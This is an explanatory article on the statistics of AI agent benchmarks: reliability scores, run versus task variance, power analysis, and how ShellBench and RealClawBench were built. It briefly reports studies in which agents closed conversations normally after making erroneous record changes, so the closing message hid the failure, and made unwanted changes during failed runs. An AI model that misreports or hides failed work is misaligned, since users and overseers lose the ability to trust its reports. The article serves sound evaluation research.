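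The first version of the formula had a mistake. As set out in Princeton University's *Methodology*, it used a variance estimate that divides by the number of runs minus one, then divided that estimate by p̂(1 − p̂) for the same task. With five runs, this ratio is 1.25 for every task with mixed results, so one minus the ratio is negative, and the software replaced it with zero. An agent that passed four runs in five therefore scored no better than one that passed three. Four readers spotted the error, and the team corrected it in the final paper.

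Even the corrected score depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but five runs can never split evenly, and its score would average 0.20. With twenty runs, it would average 0.05. The team chose to describe the observed runs rather than estimate the underlying chance of success, so scores from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable.

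An agent can score high on consistency and still fail most tasks. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public table of the results, the least accurate of the 15 agents passes 16.7% of tasks but has the fifth-highest consistency of results, at 0.80. Faults in the test can also raise the score, because a task that fails in all five runs counts as perfectly consistent. The Princeton team found that agents had failed every task that included a spreadsheet because the test harness lacked a software component for opening them.

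### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over about two years, ending with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

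Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their average chance of success more accurately. They handled tool failures well but were still sensitive to rewording. Across runs, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

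The claim of slow progress depends partly on how the team calculated the overall score, which is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. In the tracker, robustness ranges from 0.84 to 0.99, and even the agent that passes 16.7% of tasks gets 0.92. Robustness, a third of the overall score, therefore had little room to improve from the start, whereas accuracy could rise from 16.7% to 80.0%. Comparing how fast the overall score and accuracy rose is weak evidence of which quality developers have neglected.

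The score is also less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues intend. An agent that always claimed to be certain of success would get a predictability score equal to its pass rate. Consistency is also linked to accuracy, since an agent that passes 80% of runs can't score below 0.36 for consistency of results, while one that passes half can score zero. These links would tend to make reliability rise with accuracy, so the flat results on GAIA are somewhat more striking.

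The evidence is also ageing, since the 15 models include neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Opus 5. On Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra got the same result in all twenty runs on 378 of the 507 tasks, compared with 173 for GPT-5.4. It was therefore more consistent on this benchmark, but its pass rate was lower, and 147 of those 378 tasks failed in every run. Two benchmarks with one harness each are too few to establish a general law about agents, and the Princeton result is best read as a finding about models up to the middle of 2026.

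### Do the weights make sense?

Rabanser and colleagues weight the measures equally by default, but they describe their choices as subjective and advise users to choose weights that suit their own purposes. They give no evidence that equal weights predict problems in use better than other weights, and the choice affects the ranking. According to Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's consistency is 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. It ranks sixth of the 15 agents on overall reliability, but on consistency alone it would tie for eleventh with the agent that passes 16.7% of tasks.

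The consistency score gives the agent's path as much weight as its result. An auditor may want the same steps every time, but a traveller who gets a correct list has no reason to care whether the agent opened the receipts or the spreadsheet first. Rabanser and colleagues accept that path consistency can be left out for creative or open-ended work, where variety may be useful.

They keep safety out of the average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have an excellent average. The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to the other qualities. An airline wouldn't accept an agent that handles refunds erratically just because it copes well with renamed database fields. Setting a minimum standard for each quality, which they also recommend for deployment decisions, prevents a strength in one from offsetting a weakness in another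 and requires no weights. Someone still has to choose each minimum, but a company can base that choice on what its own failures cost.

### Does inconsistency matter if the user can try again?

A user who checks each result and reruns failed tasks may be satisfied with an inconsistent agent. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants became popular despite their unreliability because programmers review the code before using it. For such users, inconsistency can even be an advantage. Over twenty attempts, Kimi-K3 produced at least one passing run on 93.89% of Thinkingbox tasks, compared with 71.01% for GPT-6 Astra. If checking took no effort and failures did no harm, Kimi-K3 would be the better choice.

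However, retrying a failed task helps less than you would expect from the pass rate, because failures cluster on hard tasks. On ShellBench, when a run by GPT-6 Astra failed, at least one of the other two runs of the same task passed only 34% of the time. If the model had been equally likely to pass every task, that figure would have been 86%. Many users whose first attempt failed would therefore still have no usable result after two more.

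They would also have to notice the failure. Li and colleagues found that in 81% of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, the agent had changed a record and then ended the conversation normally, with a closing message and no open question. A user who looked up the booking could catch many of these errors, which the closing message would not reveal. The agent's confidence is also a poor guide to which results need checking. The tracker reports the chance that an agent gives a higher confidence rating to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent scores 0.54.

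A user who misses some errors when checking will still accept some wrong results, however often they repeat the job. Suppose the agent gets the traveller's list right 60% of the time, and the traveller accepts every correct list but spots only 80% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 lists, the traveller accepts 60 correct ones and 8 wrong ones, so about 12% of the accepted lists are wrong. That is down from 40% without checking, but repeating the job until a list looks right won't lower it further.

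Some failures also change the conditions for the next attempt. In 43% of the failed Thinkingbox runs, the agent had made an unwanted change. The benchmark restores the database before every run, so its pass@k covers only attempts that start fresh. If an agent issues a wrong refund in real use, the airline has to find and reverse it before the agent can try again, and the customer may already have spent the money.

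## What do hundreds of runs establish?

More runs reduce a score's error from luck, but not its error from the choice of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu derive how the two errors combine.

### Two errors in one score

The derivation uses variance, the average squared distance from the mean. An estimate's standard error, the square root of its variance, is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value.

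Suppose a suite has M tasks drawn at random from everything users would ask for, and an agent runs each task N times. The agent passes task i with probability pᵢ. The benchmark should estimate μ, the average of pᵢ over all users' tasks.

The agent's observed pass rate on task i differs from μ for two reasons. First, the task may be easier or harder than average, which accounts for a difference of pᵢ − μ. The variance of this difference over all users' tasks is the between-task variance, B. Second, the observed pass rate differs from pᵢ by luck. The result of a single run has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and averaging N independent runs divides that by N. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all users' tasks is the within-task variance, W, so luck contributes a variance of W/N on average.

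Luck in the runs has nothing to do with which tasks the suite happens to contain, so the two variances add up to B + W/N. The score is the average of M such pass rates, and averaging M independent quantities divides their variance by M:

variance of the score = (B + W/N) / M

As N grows, W/N shrinks towards zero, but B/M shrinks only when tasks are added. Anyone interested only in the tasks in the suite can leave out B, which makes the variance W/(N × M).

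Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the formula with a simulated benchmark of 20 tasks. They drew each task's chance of success at random between 0 and 1 and ran each task 20 times. The score was 0.4825, with a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gives the same score but a standard error of only 0.025. A 95% confidence interval based on that smaller figure would contain the true average only a little over half the time. When they extended the simulation to 100 runs per task, the incorrect standard error kept falling, but the correct one kept most of its value.

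Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already applied this decomposition to language-model tests and calculated how quickly the benefit of repeated runs shrinks. If questions' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

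### What 4,500 runs of one model add

ShellBench has 846 runs of each task, counting every agent in the study. Koc and colleagues tested 94 pairings of model and harness, and each pairing attempted each task nine times, three at each of three effort settings. A pairing at a single effort setting therefore ran each task only three times. GPT-6 Astra ran in five harnesses, so it made 45 attempts at each of the 100 tasks, or 4,500 in all.

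Koc and colleagues don't publish the two variances, but their three figures for GPT-6 Astra are enough to recover them. Let p be its chance of passing one run in a given group of three. The average of p is 0.625, the single-run pass rate. The average of p³ is 0.488, the share of groups in which all three runs passed. The average of 1 − (1 − p)³ is 0.751, the share with at least one pass. Multiplying out that last expression gives 3p − 3p² + p³, so

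3 × 0.625 − 3 × (average of p²) + 0.488 = 0.751

and the average of p² is 0.5373. The between-task variance is then 0.5373 − 0.625² = 0.147. The within-task variance, which is the average of p − p², is 0.625 − 0.5373 = 0.088. Putting these values into the formula gives the following standard errors, in percentage points:

| Runs of each task | For all users' tasks | For these 100 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
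| 1 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 45 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

Increasing the number of runs per task from one to 300 lowers the standard error for users' tasks by only one percentage point. GPT-6 Astra attempted each task 45 times and scored 62.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 70%. Pooling all 4,500 runs would give a standard error of 0.7 points, which would be correct if the model had attempted 4,500 different tasks once each.

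The estimated error of 3.9 points in GPT-6 Astra's overall average may be slightly too high. The groups of three come from different harnesses and effort settings, so the figure of 0.147 includes some variation between settings on the same task. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes randomly drawn tasks. ShellBench's developers wrote the tasks from descriptions of common kinds of request, so the true error could be larger, and more runs would not reveal this.

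Pooling runs is an easy mistake to make. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the standard error that treats every run as independent, though the intervals in its results tables are sounder. For GPT-4o on the 53 easiest questions in GAIA, with 64 runs of each, the paper reports an accuracy of 22.7% and an interval from 14.0% to 31.4%. The formula would have made that interval about six times narrower.

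For a fixed number of runs, the best plan is to spread them over as many tasks as possible. The luck term, W/(N × M), depends only on the total number of runs, while B/M falls as tasks are added. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

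However, new tasks cost more than new runs. Each ShellBench task needed an author and four human reviewers, while one more attempt by GPT-6 Astra cost about $1.10. Reducing that model's standard error to one point would take almost 1,500 tasks, even with unlimited runs of each. Once a team has used all its tasks, it can only repeat them, which still reduces the error slightly.

Many agent benchmarks are smaller than ShellBench. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) has 24 tasks with one run of each per test condition, so each task moves the score by 4.2 points, and an agent that passes half the tasks has a standard error of about 10 points. *AgBench* (2026), a test of assistants on personal devices, has 60 tasks. Its main results come from one sweep of 32 configurations, which took about 440 hours of device time. When some of those configurations were run two more times, the number of passes varied by up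 to 6 out of 60, or 10 points, although the broad pattern of results held.

### Is the leading model ahead?

GPT-6 Astra leads ShellBench with 62.5%, and Claude Fable 5.2 is second with 61.9%. It makes sense to check whether this 0.6-point lead is larger than the chance variation between runs on these 100 tasks before asking whether the lead would hold on other tasks.

GPT-6 Astra's standard error on these tasks is about 0.44 points. If Fable 5.2's is similar, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(0.44² + 0.44²), or about 0.6 points, which is about the size of the lead. If the two models were equally good at these tasks, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

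Koc and colleagues also report figures that support this estimate. For each model and harness, they give the standard deviation of three scores, one for each round of attempts. GPT-6 Astra's ranges from 0.3 points in the harness Hermes to 2.5 in OpenClaw and Codex. A standard deviation calculated from three numbers is very unreliable, so this range doesn't show that the model is steadier in Hermes. Combining the five harnesses gives a typical value of 1.7 points, which matches the prediction from the within-task variance for a score based on 300 runs. For Fable 5.2 the value is 1.8, and together these values again give a standard error of about 0.6 points for the lead.

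The third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, is 1.1 points behind the leader, a gap that chance could also explain. GPT-6.2 Astra is 3.7 points behind, or about seven standard errors, so it is worse on these tasks when averaged over the tested harnesses and effort settings. It might still do as well as GPT-6 Astra on a different hundred tasks.

Even with zero run noise, a test may not show which model is better. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that each give the same answers every time, one getting 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other 52. Repeating the test would give the same two-question lead, but the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation of about five questions.

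Wang criticises Terminal-Bench because its published confidence intervals reflect only variation between runs. Such intervals are correct for someone who cares only about the benchmark's particular tasks. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. Most people who read a leaderboard want to know about a wider skill, so for them the intervals are too narrow.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

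If two pupils sit different exams, the one with the higher mark may just have had the easier paper. If they sit the same exam, a hard question is hard for both, and most of its effect cancels when their marks are compared. Comparing agents task by task works in the same way. With N runs of each task by agents X and Y,

variance of the difference = (D + Wx/N + Wy/N) / M

where D is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the two agents' chances of success. The more the agents agree about which tasks are hard, the smaller D becomes. If both have the between-task variance of 0.147 found above, and their chances have a correlation of 0.5, D is also 0.147. With a correlation of 0.9, it is only 0.029.

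With the first value of D, GPT-6.2 Astra's deficit of 3.7 points has a standard error of 3.9 points, so it could easily be due to the choice of tasks. With the second, the standard error is 1.8 points, and the deficit would just about pass the usual test of significance. We can't tell which is right without task-by-task results for the two models, which ShellBench's published tables don't include.

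Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests and found that models with similar overall scores tend to do poorly on the same questions. As a result, run noise in a paired comparison is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, and averaging over many runs greatly reduces the total noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one run needs a gap of about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, or to between 2 and 4 with many runs per problem.

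This finding is consistent with the formula for a single score. Differences between tasks cause most of the uncertainty in one agent's success rate, but they largely cancel out when two similar agents are compared. Repeated runs can therefore help a developer a lot in comparing two versions of an agent, but they do little to help a user estimate how often either version will succeed.

There is less evidence for agents than for question answering. Wang's data from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard contain only one result per task, which isn't enough to separate the two kinds of noise. In one experiment on that benchmark, Wang compared two training methods that started from the same model, and the noise from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the run noise. This is an unusually favourable case because the two agents had so much in common.

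### How many runs does a small improvement need?

A power analysis calculates how much data a test needs to have a good chance of detecting a real difference. Bjarnason and colleagues use this formula for the number of sweeps of each agent:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between sweeps of the same agent, and Δ is the true improvement. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The table uses the lowest, median and highest standard deviations from the paper's experiments.

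| True improvement | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 sweeps | 36 sweeps | 51 sweeps |
| 2 points | 2 sweeps | 9 sweeps | 13 sweeps |
| 5 points | 1 sweep | 2 sweeps | 3 sweeps |

Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many sweeps. At the median, detecting a one-point gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes 18,000 runs of each agent.

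Every sweep uses the same 500 tasks, so σ contains no noise from the choice of tasks. Nine sweeps can show that an agent improved by two points on this suite, but a claim about other software problems needs more evidence. If the difference between the two agents' chances of success varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the choice of 500 tasks contributes a standard error of 0.9 points. Combined with the 0.7 points of run noise that remain after nine sweeps, this gives a standard error of 1.1 points, and a two-point gain is no longer significant.

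Miller's version of the calculation includes both kinds of noise and gives the number of tasks:

M = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D + Wx/N + Wy/N) / Δ²

Detecting a three-point difference takes 969 independent questions when D is one-ninth and there is no run noise, so Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and substantial run noise, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, but unlimited runs would only lower it to 6.6. Miller chose the variances in both examples for illustration, so the figures for an agent benchmark could be higher or lower. Even so, ShellBench's 100 tasks are far too few to separate models that are two or three points apart, unless almost exactly the same tasks are hard for both.

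*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) uses results from real benchmarks to test whether comparing agents on only part of a benchmark's tasks leads to the same decisions as using the full set. To decide which agent was better, 15% of the tasks were enough on AppWorld, a test of everyday phone and web apps, and 25% were enough on τ-bench, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. On the related SWE-bench Lite, 27% of comparisons were still undecided with 95% of the tasks, but 35% of the tasks were enough when the decision depended on a 10-point margin. The study treats the full benchmark's decision as correct, so it can't show whether the full benchmark has enough tasks.

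### The share of variance that comes from the tasks

The ratio B / (B + W) is the intraclass correlation. It equals the correlation between the results of two runs of the same task, and for GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench it is about 0.63. Medical researchers use it to check whether a test gives consistent results when repeated on the same patients. Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting it next to accuracy on agent benchmarks, and they interpret values above 0.75 as good reliability and below 0.50 as poor.

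Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on every question in GAIA's validation set. On the hardest level, GPT-4o had 6.6% accuracy and an intraclass correlation of 0.30, while GPT-5 had 44.2% accuracy and a correlation of 0.63. The researchers call this a dramatic improvement in consistency, but their figures imply a within-task variance of about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5, so GPT-4o's results varied less from run to run. GPT-4o's correlation was lower because nearly all the questions were too hard for it, which left little variance between tasks.

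A low intraclass correlation can mean that the agent is erratic or that all the tasks are about equally hard for it, as Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each task would score 0. An agent that always passes half the tasks and never passes the rest would score 1, although many users would prefer the first agent.

They also advise trusting an accuracy gain only if the intraclass correlation rises too, but this doesn't follow. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 scored 77.3% and GPT-4o scored 63.5%, both with search. GPT-5's intraclass correlation was lower (0.50 compared with 0.74). Whether the 14-point gain is real depends on its standard error, which a paired comparison over the 50 questions would give directly. The intraclass correlation is more useful for planning, because it shows how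 much of the uncertainty further runs could remove.

Estimates from a few runs also tend to be too high. For GPT-4o on GAIA's easiest level, the estimate fell from 0.65 with two runs per question to 0.56 with 64. With only two runs, pass rates differ partly by luck, so the questions seem to vary more in difficulty than they do. Subtracting W/N, the variance expected from luck, from the variance of the observed pass rates corrects for this.

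### When a hundred tasks count as fewer

The analysis so far treats the tasks as independent. But two tasks that use the same spreadsheet or contain the same trap tend to pass or fail together, so the second adds less information than the first.

Miller measured this effect with Anthropic's models on three language tests by calculating the standard error over groups of related questions. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test gave about as much information as one with a ninth as many questions, all independent. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same math problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

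If tasks come in groups of m and the results within a group have a correlation of r, then by a common approximation M tasks provide about as much information as M / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. In the AgentLens suite, two test points share each scenario. If their results had a correlation of 0.8, the suite's 32 points would be equivalent to about 18 independent tasks.

Tasks can also share a whole setting. The 507 tasks in Thinkingbox come from only five kinds of business, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that the variance formula applies again at this level, with businesses in place of tasks. Their results for the model Qwen-3.8-27b range from 45.7% in the consulting firm to 64.0% in online retail. The average has a standard error of about 1.5 points as an estimate for these five businesses and about 3.3 points as an estimate for businesses in general, though five businesses are too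 few to estimate the second figure well. The larger error is the appropriate one for a hospital or a law firm, if the average is useful to it at all.

### Failures that nobody has seen

The distinction between runs and tasks also matters for rare failures. An agent that fails with probability q has a (1 − q)ⁿ chance of completing n independent runs without a failure. After n such clean runs, the 95% upper bound on q is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

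In ShellBench, for example, none of GPT-6 Astra's 900 runs in the Codex harness failed every criterion for its task. Koc and colleagues treat such a failure as a sign that the agent delivered nothing. The 95% upper bound on the rate of these failures is about 3/900, or 0.33%. An office that gave the agent 3,000 similar jobs a year could not rule out ten empty results.

Even this bound applies only to the average over the tasks the agent ran. The 900 runs are nine attempts at each of 100 tasks. If the agent always failed on one unusual kind of request, such as one involving a folder with password-protected files, and 2% of users' requests were of this kind, a random sample of 100 tasks would have a 13% chance of containing none of them. In that case, no number of repeat runs would reveal the problem. For failures that depend entirely on the task, n is the number of tasks, so the bound is 3/100,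 or 3%.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that the grader detects the failure. If all 900 runs took place during a week when an outside service worked perfectly, they provide no evidence about what the agent does when that service goes down.

### Where many runs pay off

A team that maintains an agent may care about the particular tasks in its suite because the agent must keep doing them. For such a team, the within-task variance is what matters, and only repeated runs can measure it.

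Repeated runs reveal flaky tasks, which the agent usually passes but sometimes fails. A handful of runs on such a task often include no failures, but an agent with a 90% chance of passing a task has only a 12% chance of passing it twenty times in a row.

Hundreds of runs can also reveal regressions, where a new version of an agent gets worse at something the old version could do. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b on Thinkingbox before and after further training. Its average pass rate rose in all five businesses, by between 3.9 and 14.5 points. But across the 507 tasks, the observed pass rate rose on 291, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Some of those falls must be due to chance. The change was significant at the 5% level, in either direction, on 164 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance alone. The published counts don't separate significant falls from significant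 rises, so the number of real regressions is unclear.

Confirming a regression on one task can take hundreds of runs. If an agent passed a task half the time, 20 runs before a change and 20 after it would reveal only a shift of about 31 percentage points or more. A team would need almost 400 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%. The team could also compare two sets of runs by an unchanged agent to see how often its test raises a false alarm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such a check to look for changes in a model's behaviour.

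A single sweep would have shown only that training raised Qwen-3.8-27b's average score. Repeated runs also showed that its chance of passing a task at least once in five or twenty attempts hardly changed, while its estimated chance of passing every time went up. The training seems to have made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do, without adding many new ones.

Estimating pass^k for a single task also takes many runs. An agent with an 80% chance of passing a task will pass five runs in a row 33% of the time. An estimate of that figure has a standard error of 19 percentage points with 20 runs, and still about 6 with 200. Averages over a suite vary less, because luck on different tasks partly cancels out.

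An agent can also pass every run of a task and still be unreliable. If it passes 20 out of 20 runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 14%. At that rate, an agent that did the task once a day would have only a one-in-twenty chance of getting through a 20-day working month without a failure.

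## How is a benchmark built from what users ask for, and whom does it represent?

How closely a benchmark's tasks resemble what users ask for depends on how its makers choose them. ShellBench and RealClawBench both drew on logs of real requests, but neither gives the agent a request exactly as a user typed it. To turn the logs into tasks, people and models select, rewrite and invent material, and any of these steps can make the score differ from the success rate users would see.

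### From ten million requests to a hundred tasks

To build ShellBench, Koc and colleagues started with 10,456,576 requests to personal AI assistants, from users who had agreed to share them for research. They ran each request through an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then grouped the requests by K-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres among the lists, assigns each request to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its requests, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Requests to find a restaurant might form one cluster and requests to check an invoice another.

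The team kept the 250 largest clusters. GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 requests from each and judged 233 of the clusters coherent. It then wrote a short scenario to represent each of those 233.

Independent developers turned the scenarios into tasks. A developer first invented a user's computer, with files and simulated applications, and an automated check and two annotators judged whether it was realistic. The developer then finished building the task, including its grading rules. An automated review assessed difficulty and fairness, partly from trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and two senior reviewers had to accept the task independently. The team permanently dropped any task that failed review more than three times. The finished suite has 100 tasks.

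In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for Zainab and three others after work, using a computer with 180 files in 11 folders. A web page saved in May lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email from that afternoon mentions a private hire. Baan Thai has a free table, but at its more distant branch. One guest can't eat shellfish and another can't eat sesame. Users supplied the general pattern of such requests, while a developer made up Zainab, the guests, the emails and the outdated web page.

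### Where the tasks can depart from the requests

Keeping only the largest clusters removes rare requests. Koc and colleagues don't publish the share of all requests that the 233 clusters contain. If that share is 70%, and GPT-6 Astra's 62.5% pass rate is accurate for those requests, its pass rate over all requests could be anywhere from 44% (if it fails all the others) to 74% (if it passes them all).

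Rare requests can be the most consequential. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, warn that a suite closely matching observed frequencies will contain almost none of them. They recommend testing rare but serious cases, such as commands that destroy data, in a separate set with its own score.

Clusters also group requests by meaning, so requests in the same cluster can differ in difficulty. A request to check one taxi receipt could fall into the same cluster as a request to check forty receipts in three currencies, and a single scenario would then have to represent both.

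It is also unclear whether complications are as common in real use as in the invented workspaces. According to Koc, most tasks contain one, such as outdated records, similar-looking accounts or malicious instructions, but the team gives no figures for how often these affect real requests. If records conflict in four out of five benchmark tasks but only one in five real requests, agents will look worse on the benchmark than they would in use. Reviewers can tell whether each workspace looks plausible, but that doesn't show whether complications occur at a realistic rate across the suite.

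Every task also counts equally, whether its cluster held half a million requests or twenty thousand. This can change the average even if each task's result is correct, as in Milletarì and Kundu's two-task example. Koc and colleagues keep both the requests and their aggregate statistics private to protect users, so outsiders can't restore the original proportions.

### The reviewers partly set the score

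A suite's difficulty depends on which tasks its makers keep. *LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026), another assistant benchmark, sorts 134 tasks into 69 easy, 46 medium and 19 hard ones according to how well DeepSeek-V4-Pro did on them. Kimi-K2.7-Code, the best of the 17 models tested, averaged 95.6 out of 100 on the easy tasks, 67.3 on the medium ones and 25.9 on the hard ones, for an overall score of 76.0. With equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, the same averages would have given an overall score of 62.9.

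ShellBench's reviewers made a choice of this kind when they used trial runs to judge difficulty. Rejecting tasks that the trial models always passed would lower later scores, while rejecting tasks that seemed unfair because every run failed would raise them. Koc and colleagues don't publish the cut-offs or how many tasks were rejected for each reason, so we can't tell which effect was larger. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.5% therefore partly reflects how hard the reviewers wanted the test to be.

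Screening can also affect the ranking. If reviewers removed tasks because GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 solved them easily, those two models lost passes that other models might not have lost. On the other hand, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the scenarios and graded most of the finished tasks, which might work in its favour. Parsewave, one of the organisations behind ShellBench, has used the same process to make training tasks for leading AI companies. A model trained on such tasks may do better on ShellBench than on a real user's files.

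These doubts matter less for comparing models, which all faced the same tasks, than for generalizing from "62.5% of these runs" to "62.5% of what people ask for".

### From work sessions to 281 tasks

Lv and colleagues stayed closer to individual requests when they built RealClawBench. Their logs came from OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that is also one of ShellBench's five harnesses. They grouped 450,766 calls to the model into sessions and then filtered them in stages:

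| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| All sessions | 110,170 |
| Sessions in which the agent had tools | 76,155 |
| After removing automated messages and templates | 40,713 |
| After removing duplicates, secrets and unclear requests | 6,995 |
| Sessions with an outcome that a program could check | 5,260 |
| Candidate tasks | 414 |
| Released tasks | 281 |

Lv and colleagues chose candidates from the 40,713 cleaned sessions before applying the strictest filters, so that later filtering would not change the target mix unnoticed. They kept common kinds of request at roughly their natural share and guaranteed a minimum for rare kinds. RealClawBench therefore over-represents some rare work that a method like ShellBench's would drop.

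To turn a session into a task, the team rebuilt the starting files from evidence in the log. If the work depended on a private service, they made a stand-in or rejected the task. They rewrote the user's message as an instruction that makes sense by itself and wrote a program to check the result. They excluded work that required a judgement of taste.

Answering questions about data or existing code is the largest group, at 31.3% of the released tasks. Fixing code makes up 22.4%, creating files 20.3%, building projects 17.4% and running commands 8.5%. In one of the code-fixing tasks, the agent has to stop a program from revealing a user's access token in an error message, without breaking login.

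Lv and colleagues ran 14 models three times on every task. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 65.8% of runs, GPT-5.5 65.0% and MiMo V2.5 Pro 60.1%, while GPT-OSS 120B came last with 42.7%. Claude's 0.8-point lead over GPT-5.5 is probably within the noise between runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed only 59.8% of runs, but it passed 76.2% of tasks at least once, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 (both 75.1%).

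The team later repeated the process on newer sessions and obtained 34 more tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 71.6% of its runs on these, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.8%. If the variances resemble ShellBench's, each score has a standard error of about 7 points because there are so few tasks. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at newer work.

### Measuring the distance between two mixes of work

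Discarding more than 99% of the sessions could easily change the mix of work. To check for this, Lv and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of proportions differ. If pᵢ is the share of category i among the users' requests, qᵢ is its share in the benchmark, and mᵢ is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The result is in bits. It is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no category in common.

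Suppose 70% of users' requests are for repairs to code and 30% are for new files, while a benchmark has half of each. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4. The users' half of the formula is

½ × [0.7 log₂(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.4)] = 0.0156

and the benchmark's half is

½ × [0.5 log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.4)] = 0.0147

for a divergence of 0.030 bits. A shift of 20 percentage points thus produces a number that looks very small.

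Lv and colleagues compared the released tasks with the 76,155 tool-using sessions on four characteristics. The divergence was 0.0294 bits for task type, 0.0232 for the number of user messages, 0.0448 for the tools available and 0.0233 for the number of tool calls. Almost half of those sessions turned out to be automated or otherwise unsuitable, but comparing the tasks with the 40,713 cleaned sessions gave similar results, with a maximum divergence of 0.0389 bits.

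The match is good, but a divergence of 0.0294 bits still allows about a fifth of the tasks to be in the wrong category. The effect on an agent's score depends on how much its pass rate varies between categories. Claude Opus 4.7's pass rates range from 58.7% for fixing code to 70.1% for building projects, so moving a fifth of the tasks from one to the other would change its score by 2.3 points. Gemma 4 31B passes 25.1% of runs on file creation and 56.1% on questions about data and code, so the same shift between those categories would change its score by 6.2 points.

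Lv and colleagues also averaged each model's results with equal weight for each of the five task types, and again with equal weight for each of 31 narrower subtypes. Neither weighting changed any model's score by more than three points.

They used the same divergence to compare other benchmarks with OpenClaw use, but sorted tasks into categories shared by all the benchmarks, so the figures below can't be compared directly with the four above. The last column uses 11,638 later sessions, none of which supplied a task for the main release.

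| Task suite | Distance from original sessions (bits) | Distance from later sessions (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| SWE-bench | 0.615 | 0.640 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.905 | 0.922 |
| OSWorld | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| WebArena | 1.000 | 1.000 |

About 27% of RealClawBench's tasks would have to change category to match the mix in the original sessions, compared with about 80% of SWE-bench's. OSWorld, which tests desktop work, and WebArena, which uses copies of websites, share no category with these sessions. Lv and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the two suites' tasks unrealistic. People use desktop programs and websites, but this group didn't use OpenClaw for the kinds of work in those suites.

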